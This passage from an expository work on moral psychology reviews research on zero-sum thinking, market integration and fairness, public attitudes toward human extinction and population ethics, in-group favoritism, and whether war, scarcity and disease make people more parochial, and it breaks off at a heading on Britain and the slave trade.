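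These are associations, and some may have other causes. Optimistic parents, for example, may both get ahead and raise optimistic children. People may also remember their grandparents' fortunes in a way that suits their politics. But it is hard to explain all the results this way, since people don't choose whether their ancestors were enslaved.

A purely evolved account has trouble explaining this variation, because if everyone inherits the same assumption that others' gains are our losses, that assumption can't explain why some Americans hold zero-sum beliefs and others don't. Bendixen (2019), in *Sense or non-sense?*, criticizes Boyer and Petersen for relying so heavily on features that all human minds share. Boyer and Petersen can reply that an evolved system only makes a belief easy to accept, and that what people hear determines whether they accept it. But they also think people mostly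 make up their economic opinions on the spot, which is hard to reconcile with a pattern that seems to last for generations.

The pattern would make more sense if people learned from experience how often one person's gain is another's loss. Slaveholders enriched themselves by exploiting the people they enslaved, so a family that lived through slavery had good reason to think in zero-sum terms. The capacity to learn this may well have evolved, but history would then explain which conclusion people reached.

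### Hayek on the demand for a just distribution

Hayek argued that the demand for a just distribution is a mistaken leftover from life in small bands. Members of a band could decide together what each of them deserved, he said, but millions of strangers can coordinate their work only through market prices, which don't reward people according to what they deserve. He thought the customs that sustain markets had spread because societies that adopted them did better. He feared that these customs were weakening and the old instinct was returning, because more people were growing up as members of large organizations and had little experience of the market.

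The charge that Hayek presented his own politics as a lesson of evolution is more plausible because others have drawn quite different conclusions from similar ideas. Boyer (2021), in *How People Think about the Economy*, contrasts Singer with the economist Paul Rubin. Rubin emphasized that people evolved to choose their own partners and reject bad ones, and thought this supported free exchange. Singer emphasized sharing and mutual help, which he thought supported generous welfare. Boyer thinks both are right about the psychology, because people have both sets of motives.

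Even if Hayek's history is right, it supports his conclusion less than he supposed. Foragers typically share large game with the whole band and keep gathered food mostly for close kin. Boyer and Petersen explain the difference by luck. Someone who gathers roots can usually count on finding some, but a good hunter can come home with nothing for days, so sharing meat insures everyone against bad luck. A voter who supports benefits for people who lose their jobs in a recession may be responding to the same kind of bad luck. Recessions are hard to predict too, so the instinct to share may still serve its original purpose of insuring people against it.

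### Market experience and fairness to strangers

Hayek's account suggests that people with the least experience of markets should care most about fair shares. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and his colleagues published experiments on a related question, run in 15 populations ranging from Hadza foragers to townspeople in Missouri. They measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. Participants played several games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. The sum was about a day's local wages, and the recipient came from the player's own community.

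As in the earlier experiments in small-scale societies, people offered more where households bought more of their food. Average offers in the dictator game ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Hadza to nearly half in Missouri. Belonging to a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, also predicted larger offers. Henrich and his colleagues estimated that a member of such a religion in a fully market-based community would offer about 23 percentage points more than a nonmember in a community without markets.

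Henrich and his colleagues think that markets work better when people treat strangers fairly, and that communities therefore developed norms of fair dealing as they began to trade more. If so, institutions have changed how an evolved response works, and people's treatment of strangers isn't fixed by what suited life in a forager camp. But the study didn't control which communities had markets, so communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade.

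These results count against the idea that markets suppress an ancient wish to share equally with everyone. They are weaker evidence against Hayek, who was concerned with solidarity among people who know each other. The Hadza share meat widely in camp, which is compatible with keeping most of an experimenter's money when the other person is anonymous.

The games also measured how people treat strangers, not what they believe about trade. Johnson and colleagues' participants presumably buy nearly everything they eat, yet fewer than half thought both buyer and seller gained from the sale of a bottle of olive oil. Shopping may teach people to deal fairly with a shopkeeper without teaching them that the customer gains too.

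## Human extinction and people not yet born

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He wrote that most people see a greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

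If only deaths count, most people are right. In a world of 8 billion, the less destructive war kills 7.92 billion people, and extinction kills another 80 million. Parfit was thinking about what would come afterwards. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were compressed into a day, the past 5,000 years would last less than half a second.

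Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would therefore see extinction as by far the worst crime anyone could commit. Parfit thought that people who care little about the sum of happiness could agree, because they may care most about science, art and progress toward a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

### Comparing 80 percent with everyone

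In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They used 80 percent rather than 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst (83 percent of the British sample) were then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues describe people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they choose the difference between the second and third.

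Other participants read one of four changed versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras. In another, they killed nobody but left people unable to have children. The third kept the original wording and added a reminder that humanity could have a long future, even after a catastrophe, unless it went extinct. In the fourth, humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

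| Version | British sample (1,251) | American sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | Not tested |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Every change raised the share significantly except sterilization in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for those who die in the catastrophe and overlook what comes later. The zebra version is weak evidence for this, because people may care more about zebras as a species than about individual zebras, but more about individual humans than about humans as a species. Sterilization is a better test because it ends humanity's future without killing anyone, but its effect was significant only in the British sample.

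The reminder is the best evidence that people overlook the future, since it roughly doubled the share in both countries by pointing out something participants could have worked out for themselves. But participants also learned from it that survivors could recover, which the original version didn't mention. A participant who assumed that civilization would never recover from losing 80 percent of its people would have thought there was less left to lose. In the version with the very good future, recovery was certain, so that version's larger effect may not come only from how good the future was.

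Schubert and colleagues also gave the original version to people who considered reducing extinction risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Answers are therefore related to what people work on, though many of these participants had probably come across Parfit's argument before. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments.

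### What priority people give to preventing it

For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2022 and 2024 and Chinese participants in 2023 about extinction, including what society should do about it. In each survey, 66 to 70 percent said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good.

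In the 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be society's highest priority. The median participant thought the world spent 2 percent of its income on this and should spend 11 percent. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, preventing extinction came sixth on average, ahead of transportation and car crashes but behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

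That average combines ranks from people who disagreed sharply. Their ranks for extinction had a standard deviation of 2.73, while random ranks would have one of about 2.3, so many participants must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

### Six proposed reasons for low concern

People may think extinction is too unlikely to worry about. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent in the American surveys, close to the 6 percent that experts gave in another survey, and 15 percent in China. In an earlier study, however, only 3.1 percent of participants expected extinction within 100 years, so estimates depend a good deal on the question. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, and most people in both countries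 named a figure higher than their own estimate of the risk.

These answers suggest that low probability matters, but people may not reason this way. In the 2022 survey, 63 percent said extinction should be the top priority and 71 percent implied that it wasn't likely enough to be the top priority, so at least a third must have done both. In a later experiment with 568 people, some spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. The lesson lowered the median estimate of extinction's likelihood from 12 to 5 percent but didn't change the priority people gave to preventing it. Either people weren't basing their priorities on their estimates, or the lesson also made them take the stakes more seriously, by just enough to offset the lower estimates.

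Some evidence suggests that people are insensitive to large numbers. On the square-root curve, the first 6.4 billion deaths seem about eight and a half times as bad as the last 1.6 billion, although there are only four times as many. But people who simply count the dead give the same answer as people who feel numb, so the 80 percent question can't distinguish between the two. Coleman and colleagues tested sensitivity to numbers more directly with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. When they then answered the same question about extinction, their median was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among people who hadn't considered the city. The comparison made them take more account of scale, or at least feel that the second number should be lower. It didn't significantly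 change how they ranked extinction against healthcare and other issues.

Coleman and colleagues suspect that these priorities are relatively fixed. But people in the city experiment leaned slightly toward preventing extinction, whether or not they had considered the city, while people in the experiment with the lesson leaned slightly toward current issues. It is hard to say why they differed, because the samples and the preceding questions were different, but if priorities were really fixed, people in both experiments should have leaned the same way.

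The surveys show no sign that people underestimate the chance of extinction, which counts against some writers' argument that people neglect risks when they can't recall an example. The lack of a precedent might still make extinction hard to imagine vividly, but none of these studies tested that. The lack of an identifiable victim is an even weaker explanation. Large studies mostly find that identifying a victim makes little difference, and participants who chose the first 80 percent of deaths as the greater loss gave great weight to billions of unnamed people.

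In the 2022 survey, 92 percent of respondents said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. When asked to rate how much various actors could achieve on a seven-point scale, they gave governments an average of 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. Doubt about their own influence may explain why few people act themselves, but it doesn't explain why they would want governments to prioritize extinction only just ahead of transportation. People may also believe that the risk can be reduced in principle but doubt that anyone knows how. Coleman and colleagues didn't examine this possibility.

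The remaining explanation is that people discount benefits and harms far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 370 deaths 200 years from now. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, a survey from March 2024, found that participants who divided resources between generations gave less weight to distant ones. Discounting could help explain why people don't find extinction uniquely bad, but not why they would neglect a disaster that might kill them or their children this century. People must also give the distant future some weight, because a promise of utopia changed so many answers.

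*Responsibility to future generations*, a 2024 study, likewise found concern for later generations in 34 countries, even if people alive now would be worse off. Political views, age and gender made almost no difference. In older European surveys, the share expressing such concern ranged from 25 to 79 percent, but those surveys measured it differently. In one, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while another offered a checklist. Some people who care about future generations may rarely think of them until someone asks.

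### Whether anyone loses if nobody is born

Giving low priority to preventing extinction is a failure only if extinction matters more than people think. Nearly everyone agrees that killing 8 billion people would be terrible, but people disagree about how much it matters that future generations would never be born.

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." One defense of this view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If nobody is born after 2100, no one has missed out on a life. Extinction would still be a catastrophe for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss. On this view, people who think the first 80 percent of deaths make a greater difference than the last 20 percent are right.

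Most people who accept Narveson's view that creating a happy person is neutral still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be full of suffering. Some future lives will certainly be miserable, so if happy lives add no value to offset them, extinction might seem to be an improvement. Philosophers disagree about whether this awkward conclusion follows.

In a 1983 paper, *The Further Future*, Parfit argues against the idea that only effects on particular people matter. He points out that someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child didn't exist when he left it there. He then imagines a community that chooses a cheap but risky energy policy. People live somewhat better for two centuries, after which a catastrophe kills and injures thousands.

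The choice of policy also affects who is born, because it changes whom people meet and when they have children. After two centuries, the victims of the catastrophe are people who would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living until then, the risky policy wasn't worse for them. Most people still think the community did something wrong. In a later talk, Parfit said such effects are just as bad as they would be if the same people had existed either way.

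His example supports caring about how well future people live, but it doesn't by itself show that future people have to exist. Both energy policies lead to a populated world, so one can object to harming the people in it and still be neutral about whether anyone lives there at all. To count extinction as a loss of lives, one must also hold that a happy life that never begins is a loss.

Anyone who does hold this gets very large numbers. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated conservatively that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth

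10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

or more than everyone now alive. But adding up lives in this way has a consequence that Parfit himself could not accept. If only the total matters, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everyone is very happy. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted that he had found no theory that avoided it and also solved the problem about energy policies.

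Some reasons to care about extinction don't depend on adding up lives. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, participants gave the most weight to the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people can still think it would be terrible to lose everything humans have built and learned.

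### How many people there should be

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary people share Narveson's neutrality. In one study, 157 Americans imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale where 4 meant no change, their average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. They thought the happy person made the world better by about as much as the unhappy person made it worse. A second study of 369 people found the same symmetry in an empty world and in one with 10 billion people, although ratings were less extreme in the populated world.

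So neutrality about creating people probably doesn't explain why so few find extinction uniquely bad. But approving of one more happy person doesn't imply valuing each of 10¹⁶ people equally. Another 402 participants chose between happy civilizations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion, and their median ideal population was 1.5 million. Some participants said they worried about crowding, even though the instructions ruled out shortages and overpopulation and included several Earth-like planets.

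Average happiness also mattered to people. They strongly preferred 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 to 6,000 at a level of 40, although the total happiness is equal. In another study, participants preferred 1,000 people at a level of 100 to a billion at a level of 50, although the larger population has half a million times as much total happiness. Asking participants to think long and hard moved answers toward the larger total, but on average people still leaned toward the smaller population.

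These are early results about very abstract choices. Reinstein, who summarized two expert evaluations of the paper, called it a strong start but wanted more research before drawing confident conclusions about what people generally think. Fewer than half of the participants who chose between 4,000 and 6,000 people recognized that the totals were the same, though those who did showed the same preference.

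People's view of extinction may also depend on how good they expect the future to be. Caviola and colleagues' participants thought it better for a world to exist only if it had about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering, even when they knew the two were equally intense. Schubert and colleagues found that Americans expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and that those who expected a better one thought extinction worse (r = 0.51). A pessimist who isn't alarmed by the loss of the distant future may have thought about that future and expected it to be bad.

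Under the reflective standard, only some people are making a mistake. The reminder about the long term raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States, which is a rough estimate of how many would change their answer after thinking about the future. That estimate may be too high, because participants weren't also reminded of the opposing argument that people who are never born can't miss anything.

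### Descendants in the ancestral setting

Until the last century, people could do almost nothing to cause or prevent human extinction, so natural selection could not favor concern about it. But natural selection works through descendants, so Hamilton's rule is hard to reconcile with some writers' stronger view that people evolved to ignore the future altogether.

Relatedness halves with each generation, from 0.5 for a child to 0.25 for a grandchild and 0.125 for a great-grandchild. But in a steady population, in which each couple raises two children, the number of descendants doubles. A person has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so

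2 × 0.5 = 4 × 0.25 = 8 × 0.125 = 1.

An act that helped every descendant in a generation equally would therefore benefit the person's genes as much in the third generation as in the first. Concern for later generations was probably limited because foragers had few ways to affect them and could not foresee what they would need. When foragers could affect them, as when a group held land that its grandchildren would live on, selection would have favored concern for the lineage.

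There is no direct evidence of what Pleistocene people felt about distant descendants, but concern for them is easy to find today. People who express more concern for future generations also tend to care more about their own legacy, according to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (2024). Half of the participants in the March 2024 survey learned how many descendants they could expect to have over the next 250 years before they judged climate policies. The researchers reasoned that people would feel closer to later generations if they thought of them as kin.

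This appeal extends the evolved motive far beyond close kin. After about ten generations, or 250 years, a descendant's relatedness is 1/1,024, and even a person with a thousand such descendants would be practically unrelated to nearly everyone else alive then. Concern for their lineage can give people a reason to want humanity to survive, since their own line depends on it, but it gives them much less reason to care how other people's descendants live.

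## Favoring one's own group, and how threat and scarcity affect it

Parochial concern means giving more moral weight or help to members of one's own group than to outsiders, as when someone cares more about her own descendants than about other people's. People show it toward relatives, football clubs and countries. Some theorists think it evolved through war between ancient groups, and some philosophers think it rises and falls with danger and hardship.

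### Groups that mean almost nothing

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, tested whether people discriminate when they have nothing to gain and no history of hostility. As Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*, boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers privately told each boy that his answers had placed him in one of two groups, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided money between anonymous boys from the two groups.

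The boys consistently favored their own group, even when this meant a smaller combined total for the two groups. One set of options ranged from 7 points for a member of the boy's own group and 1 for a member of the other group to 19 and 25 points, respectively. A boy who chose the first option accepted 12 fewer points for his own group to keep it ahead.

Children favor their own group from an early age, even when the groups are new to everyone. Dunham (2018) argues in *Mere Membership* that rich social learning therefore can't explain the effect. But children may already have learned from school and games that teammates stick together.

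*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) found favoritism toward such groups in every country studied. The 1,850 participants repeatedly chose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player got much more. The odds of a generous choice were 4.6 times as high when the other player was an insider. For example, someone who was generous to outsiders 20 percent of the time would be generous to insiders 53 percent of the time. However, participants had just competed against an outsider for a bonus, so the groups weren't quite meaningless.

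The average effect across many experiments is smaller. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined earlier studies and found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by d = 0.32, about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, a random person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 percent of the time. The difference was 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where the recipient can't affect the giver, and 0.42 in games where each player's earnings depended on the other. Much of the favoritism may therefore come from expecting insiders to cooperate in return.

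People also favor compatriots. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people make 12 decisions. For each one, participants received ten units of money and could keep them or give some to a partner, who would receive double. They gave more to compatriots than to other partners in all 42 countries. The difference was statistically significant in 39 countries and averaged d = 0.22. The money was imaginary for most participants, but favoritism was about the same in three countries where the researchers paid some participants real money.

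A later analysis of these data found that 48 percent of people gave more to compatriots than to others, 32 percent gave less, and 20 percent made no distinction. Each person made only four decisions about compatriots, so chance probably put some people in the wrong category. Even so, the results suggest that not everyone favors compatriots, although people in every country do on average.

### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

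People can treat insiders better than outsiders because they are especially kind to insiders or especially unkind to outsiders. Researchers can distinguish these motives by adding a partner whose group is unknown. Suppose people give $5 to insiders and $4 to outsiders. Giving the unidentified partner $4 would mean they are favoring insiders, while giving $5 would mean they are penalizing outsiders.

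Balliet and his colleagues found mainly favoritism toward insiders. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that people were more motivated to cooperate with insiders than to harm outsiders. This method is imperfect because participants may guess which group an unidentified partner belongs to.

People may also be harsher toward members of their own group when competing with them. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, used a contest in which an attacker and a defender each had ten units and secretly decided how much to spend on the fight. Whatever they spent was lost. An attacker who spent more than the defender took everything the defender had kept. Across 51 countries, people spent more on both attack and defense when their opponent was a compatriot. In a British sample, people trusted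 compatriots more in one game but attacked them harder in another.

*How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (Max Planck Institute, 2025) describes a tool that researchers developed to measure helpfulness and favoritism separately, because one can occur without the other.

If equal lives deserve equal weight, giving less to a foreigner simply because she is foreign is a failure. Many people would defend some national favoritism on reflection, because citizens pay taxes for one another's schools and hospitals. Romano's participants also expected compatriots to give more, so they may have seen compatriots as safer partners. Favoring people because they supposedly miscount dots the same way is much harder to defend.

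### How war could favor altruism

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a simulation to ask how people could have evolved both to make sacrifices for their group and to be hostile to outsiders. Each trait seems to leave the individual worse off. An altruist in the simulation gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, but shares that benefit with 25 others and gets back less than 0.001. A hostile person loses the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups.

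The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. Each adult is either altruistic or not, and either hostile or tolerant. Everyone starts out tolerant and non-altruistic, and random mutation introduces the other types. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile fight. In every generation each group meets another, and the meeting is more likely to turn hostile if either group has many hostile members.

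Suppose 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are fighters. If their meeting turns hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between these shares, 0.3. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, set the stronger group's chance of winning at

½ + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65,

and otherwise the war is a draw. About 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, another 2.5 × 0.3 = 75 percent of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' children take their places.

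A fighter would usually leave more offspring if he stopped fighting or stopped being altruistic. But groups with many fighters tend to replace groups with few, which can more than make up for this. Altruism and hostility can spread together, though neither would last without the other. The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people are fighters and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. In the peaceful state, 4 percent are fighters and 24 percent of meetings are hostile. The population can move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and can also move back.

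The model therefore doesn't imply that humans must be warlike. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. In the model, fighters also become rarer when groups are larger or people move between them more often, so the forager ties described earlier are relevant.

The link between altruism and hostility in the model depends partly on its rule about who fights. Tolerant altruists never fight, even when another group attacks, but real people can defend their village and still welcome traders. If tolerant altruists could defend their groups, hostility might be less useful.

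### The dispute over ancient war

In the model's warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population dies in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate more than three times as high for early humans, based on archaeology and records of recent peoples. Critics reply that many of the warlike societies cited as evidence farmed or herded, so they had crops or livestock worth seizing.

A 2021 reexamination of 61 skeletons from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan at least 13,400 years old, found injuries on 41. Some injuries had healed before death, which suggests repeated attacks rather than one massacre. The site dates from near the end of the Pleistocene, and archaeologists lack evidence of widespread war in earlier periods, but so few older skeletons survive that this absence proves little.

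In 2013, the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg reviewed 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies. Lone killers committed more than half of them, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes and similar causes rather than war. Recent foragers may have fought less than their ancestors, because states suppressed their wars, or more, because outsiders took their land.

Good relations between groups could also have been useful, because food supplies vary from place to place and a family with friends elsewhere has somewhere to go when its own food runs out. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner described how !Kung families kept up gift exchanges with partners in distant camps. When food ran short in 1974, about half the people in one area moved in with their exchange partners. These partners were friends and often relatives, so the example is evidence of tolerance between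 camps but not of tolerance toward complete strangers.

Scarcity could have favored either raiding neighbors or being on good terms with them. Choi and Bowles cite research in which natural disasters and periodic shortages were the most important correlates of war among foragers. The same shortages would have made distant friends more valuable.

### Exclusion as a conditional response

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose that people evolved to exclude outsiders when they detect signs of attack, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources, but can become more inclusive when conditions are safe and prosperous. They compare this to a water flea that grows protective armor only if it detects chemicals from predators. They think this flexibility helps explain both historical gains in inclusion and why those gains could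 be lost.

They accept that ancient groups often competed violently, but their hypothesis requires only that outsiders were sometimes dangerous and sometimes useful, and that people could tell which from the available cues. One objection is that human flexibility, unlike the flea's armor, may be under deliberate control, since a frightened person can still decide to help a foreigner.

If Buchanan and Powell are right, the same people should become less willing to help outsiders when danger rises, and more willing when it passes. If people became kinder to insiders, the gap between how they treat the two groups would widen, but that wouldn't show that their concern for outsiders had shrunk. Nor would it support the hypothesis if people became meaner to everyone.

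Romano and colleagues (2021) found that favoritism toward compatriots was unrelated to historical levels of disease, the rule of law or government effectiveness. This contradicts the prediction that people discriminate more in countries with more disease and weaker institutions. However, Fischer and Derham's *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?* (2016) pooled data from 21,266 people in 18 societies and found support for the idea that people favor their group to reduce uncertainty.

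Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found mixed results. Favoritism was stronger in countries with less effective governments and in countries with more COVID-19 deaths. The researchers also count their result on historical disease as support for the hypothesis, but favoritism was weaker in countries that had historically had more disease. Countries differ in many other ways, so none of these comparisons can show what causes favoritism.

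### Cooperation after war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?*, a 2016 review by Michal Bauer and his colleagues, covers nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more violence in war tended afterwards to take part more in community groups and to cooperate more. Far fewer studies measured how these people treated outsiders, and those results were weaker and less consistent.

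In a 2014 study, Bauer and colleagues tested children in Georgia six months after its 2008 war with Russia, and adults in Sierra Leone about a decade after its civil war. Participants who had been more exposed to war between the ages of about 7 and 20 were more likely to share equally with members of their own group. Their treatment of outsiders did not change in the same way. The gap between how they treated the two groups therefore widened, but this doesn't show that they cared less about outsiders.

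People who have suffered in war sometimes become kinder to outsiders. The political scientists Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse studied Liberians who took in refugees from Ivory Coast in 2010 and 2011. Those who had experienced violence in Liberia's civil war hosted more refugees and showed less bias against people from other ethnic groups. Their own suffering may have helped them sympathize with the refugees.

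Romano, Gross and De Dreu's experiments in Kenya also count against a general effect of conflict. The Luo and Kikuyu have a history of violent clashes, while the Kamba and Luhya have been on more peaceful terms. These histories made no difference to whether people competed harder against insiders or outsiders. But the researchers compared communities, and a person from a community with a violent past may have seen no violence herself.

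People who live through war are not a random sample, since attackers may choose certain villages and less cooperative people may leave afterwards. Bauer and his colleagues give reasons to think that much of the violence was indiscriminate, which makes it more plausible that war caused the extra cooperation. The evidence that war caused hostility to outsiders is much weaker.

### Scarcity and the perception of race

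In *Economic scarcity alters the perception of race*, Amy Krosch and David Amodio (2014) asked Americans to classify digital blends of Black and white faces. People who believed that Black people's gains came at white people's expense needed less of the Black face in a blend to call it Black. In another experiment, thinking about scarcity had a similar effect.

In further experiments, Krosch and Amodio had participants repeatedly choose which of two distorted images looked more like a Black face, and combined the chosen images into a composite. The composites that people produced under scarcity looked darker and more stereotypically Black. When other people divided money between the faces, they gave less to those composites.

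This suggests how scarcity could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't show that a recession has this effect. The researchers made one group think about scarcity and had a different group divide the money. In addition, Jeremy Cone and his colleagues showed in 2021 that studies in which raters judge composites made by many participants produce too many false positives. Many raters may agree that two composites differ even if another group of participants would have produced no such difference.

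Scarcity can also set members of the same group against one another. Romano, Gross and De Dreu found that people competed harder against members of their own group when they perceived its resources as scarce. This makes sense if a person's closest rivals for jobs, land or water are usually her neighbors. The finding is a problem for the hypothesis that scarcity mainly turns people against outsiders.

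### Disease and the pandemic

In 2004, Jason Faulkner and his colleagues found that Canadians who had just seen pictures about germs were less favorable to immigrants from unfamiliar countries than those who had seen pictures about accidents. The researchers suggested this was because outsiders might once have carried infections to which the group had no resistance.

Later studies suggest that avoiding disease has less to do with group membership. In 2018, Florian van Leeuwen and Michael Bang Petersen asked people in the United States and India about contact with men who did or did not look ill. People wanted to avoid the men who looked ill, and whether the men belonged to another ethnic group made little difference to this reaction. In 2016, Joshua Tybur and his colleagues analyzed surveys of 11,501 people in 30 countries. People more easily disgusted by signs of infection tended to be more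 attached to traditional norms, but disgust was less closely related to support for barriers between groups.

Vojtěch Bartoš and his colleagues found better evidence that reminders of COVID-19 made people more hostile to foreigners. They surveyed 2,186 people in the Czech Republic during the first lockdown and asked a random group to think about the pandemic before deciding how much money other people should lose. Because the group was chosen at random, the reminder probably caused the increase in hostility, but it would have brought to mind lost jobs and closed borders as well as infection.

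The FBI recorded 158 hate incidents against Asian Americans in 2019 and 279 in 2020. The timing suggests that the pandemic contributed, but politicians were also blaming China for the virus, and victims may have become more likely to report attacks. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup point out that Western countries bought a large share of the world's vaccines for their own people before sending doses abroad. This was parochial, but those governments had always put their own citizens first, so it doesn't show that the pandemic made them more parochial.

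Other kinds of help increased. According to the *World Happiness Report* (2022), donations, volunteering and help to strangers in 2021 were together almost 25 percent above pre-pandemic levels. The Gallup survey behind these figures doesn't record whether the strangers were foreigners, so people may have become more generous mainly within their own countries.

### Wars since 2022

The share of Ukrainians with a good opinion of Russia fell from 34 percent in early February 2022 to 2 percent in May, after Russia invaded, according to the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. The invasion is the obvious cause, but the drop was a response to a particular attacker, so we can infer little from it about how Ukrainians felt toward outsiders in general.

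In the rest of Europe, the war brought higher energy prices, fear of a wider conflict, and millions of refugees. Kirk Bansak and his colleagues ran the same experiment in 15 European countries in 2016 and 2022, with 33,000 participants in all. Participants judged profiles of asylum seekers who differed in features such as nationality, religion and job. Support rose slightly between the two years, and the arrival of Ukrainians did not reduce support for refugees from elsewhere.

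Buchanan and Powell could reply that most Europeans still felt safe. That may be true, but unless they specify in advance how much danger should make people exclusionary, they could use the same reply to explain away almost any failure to find the effect.

The European Union gave Ukrainians an immediate right to live and work there, which it had not given Syrians in 2015. idw's *People like to share* (2026) reports a 25-country study in which people were more generous to foreigners who seemed culturally similar. Cultural similarity may partly explain the difference in treatment, but Ukraine's border with the EU and a shared fear of Russia may also have contributed.

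In July 2025, the Israel Democracy Institute asked Israelis about reports of famine and suffering in Gaza. Among Jewish respondents, 79 percent said they were not very troubled or not troubled at all, while 86 percent of Arab respondents said they were troubled. The difference shows how closely concern followed group membership during the war. Some respondents may also have disbelieved the reports. Without a comparable survey from before October 2023, the results can't show how much the war had reduced concern.

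## The historical widening of moral concern

Many historians and philosophers think that, despite setbacks such as wars, people have come to care about more and more outsiders over the centuries. The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky took this view in his *History of European Morals* (1869). At first, he wrote, the benevolent affections "embrace merely the family", and the circle then widens to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Singer used this passage as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that altruism had already spread from the family and tribe to the nation and race, largely because people can reason, and that it should extend to every being that can suffer.

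Lecky's starting point is probably wrong, because foragers live mostly among non-relatives, so any widening began from a circle larger than the family.

The claim that moral concern has widened can mean that laws protect more beings, that attitudes have become more inclusive, or that people treat outsiders better. Sometimes all three change together, as they did with interracial marriage in the United States. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94 percent did. The Supreme Court struck down the last state bans in 1967. Some people may tell a pollster what they think they ought to say, but behavior changed too. The share of newlyweds who married someone of another race or ethnicity rose from 3 percent in 1967 to 17 percent in 2015.

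People can also come to treat others better without any change in their attitudes. Murder has declined steeply in Europe since about 1450. Buchanan and Powell's *Moral progress* attributes this largely to states getting better at keeping the peace, and not to people becoming less willing to kill.

### Britain and the slave trade

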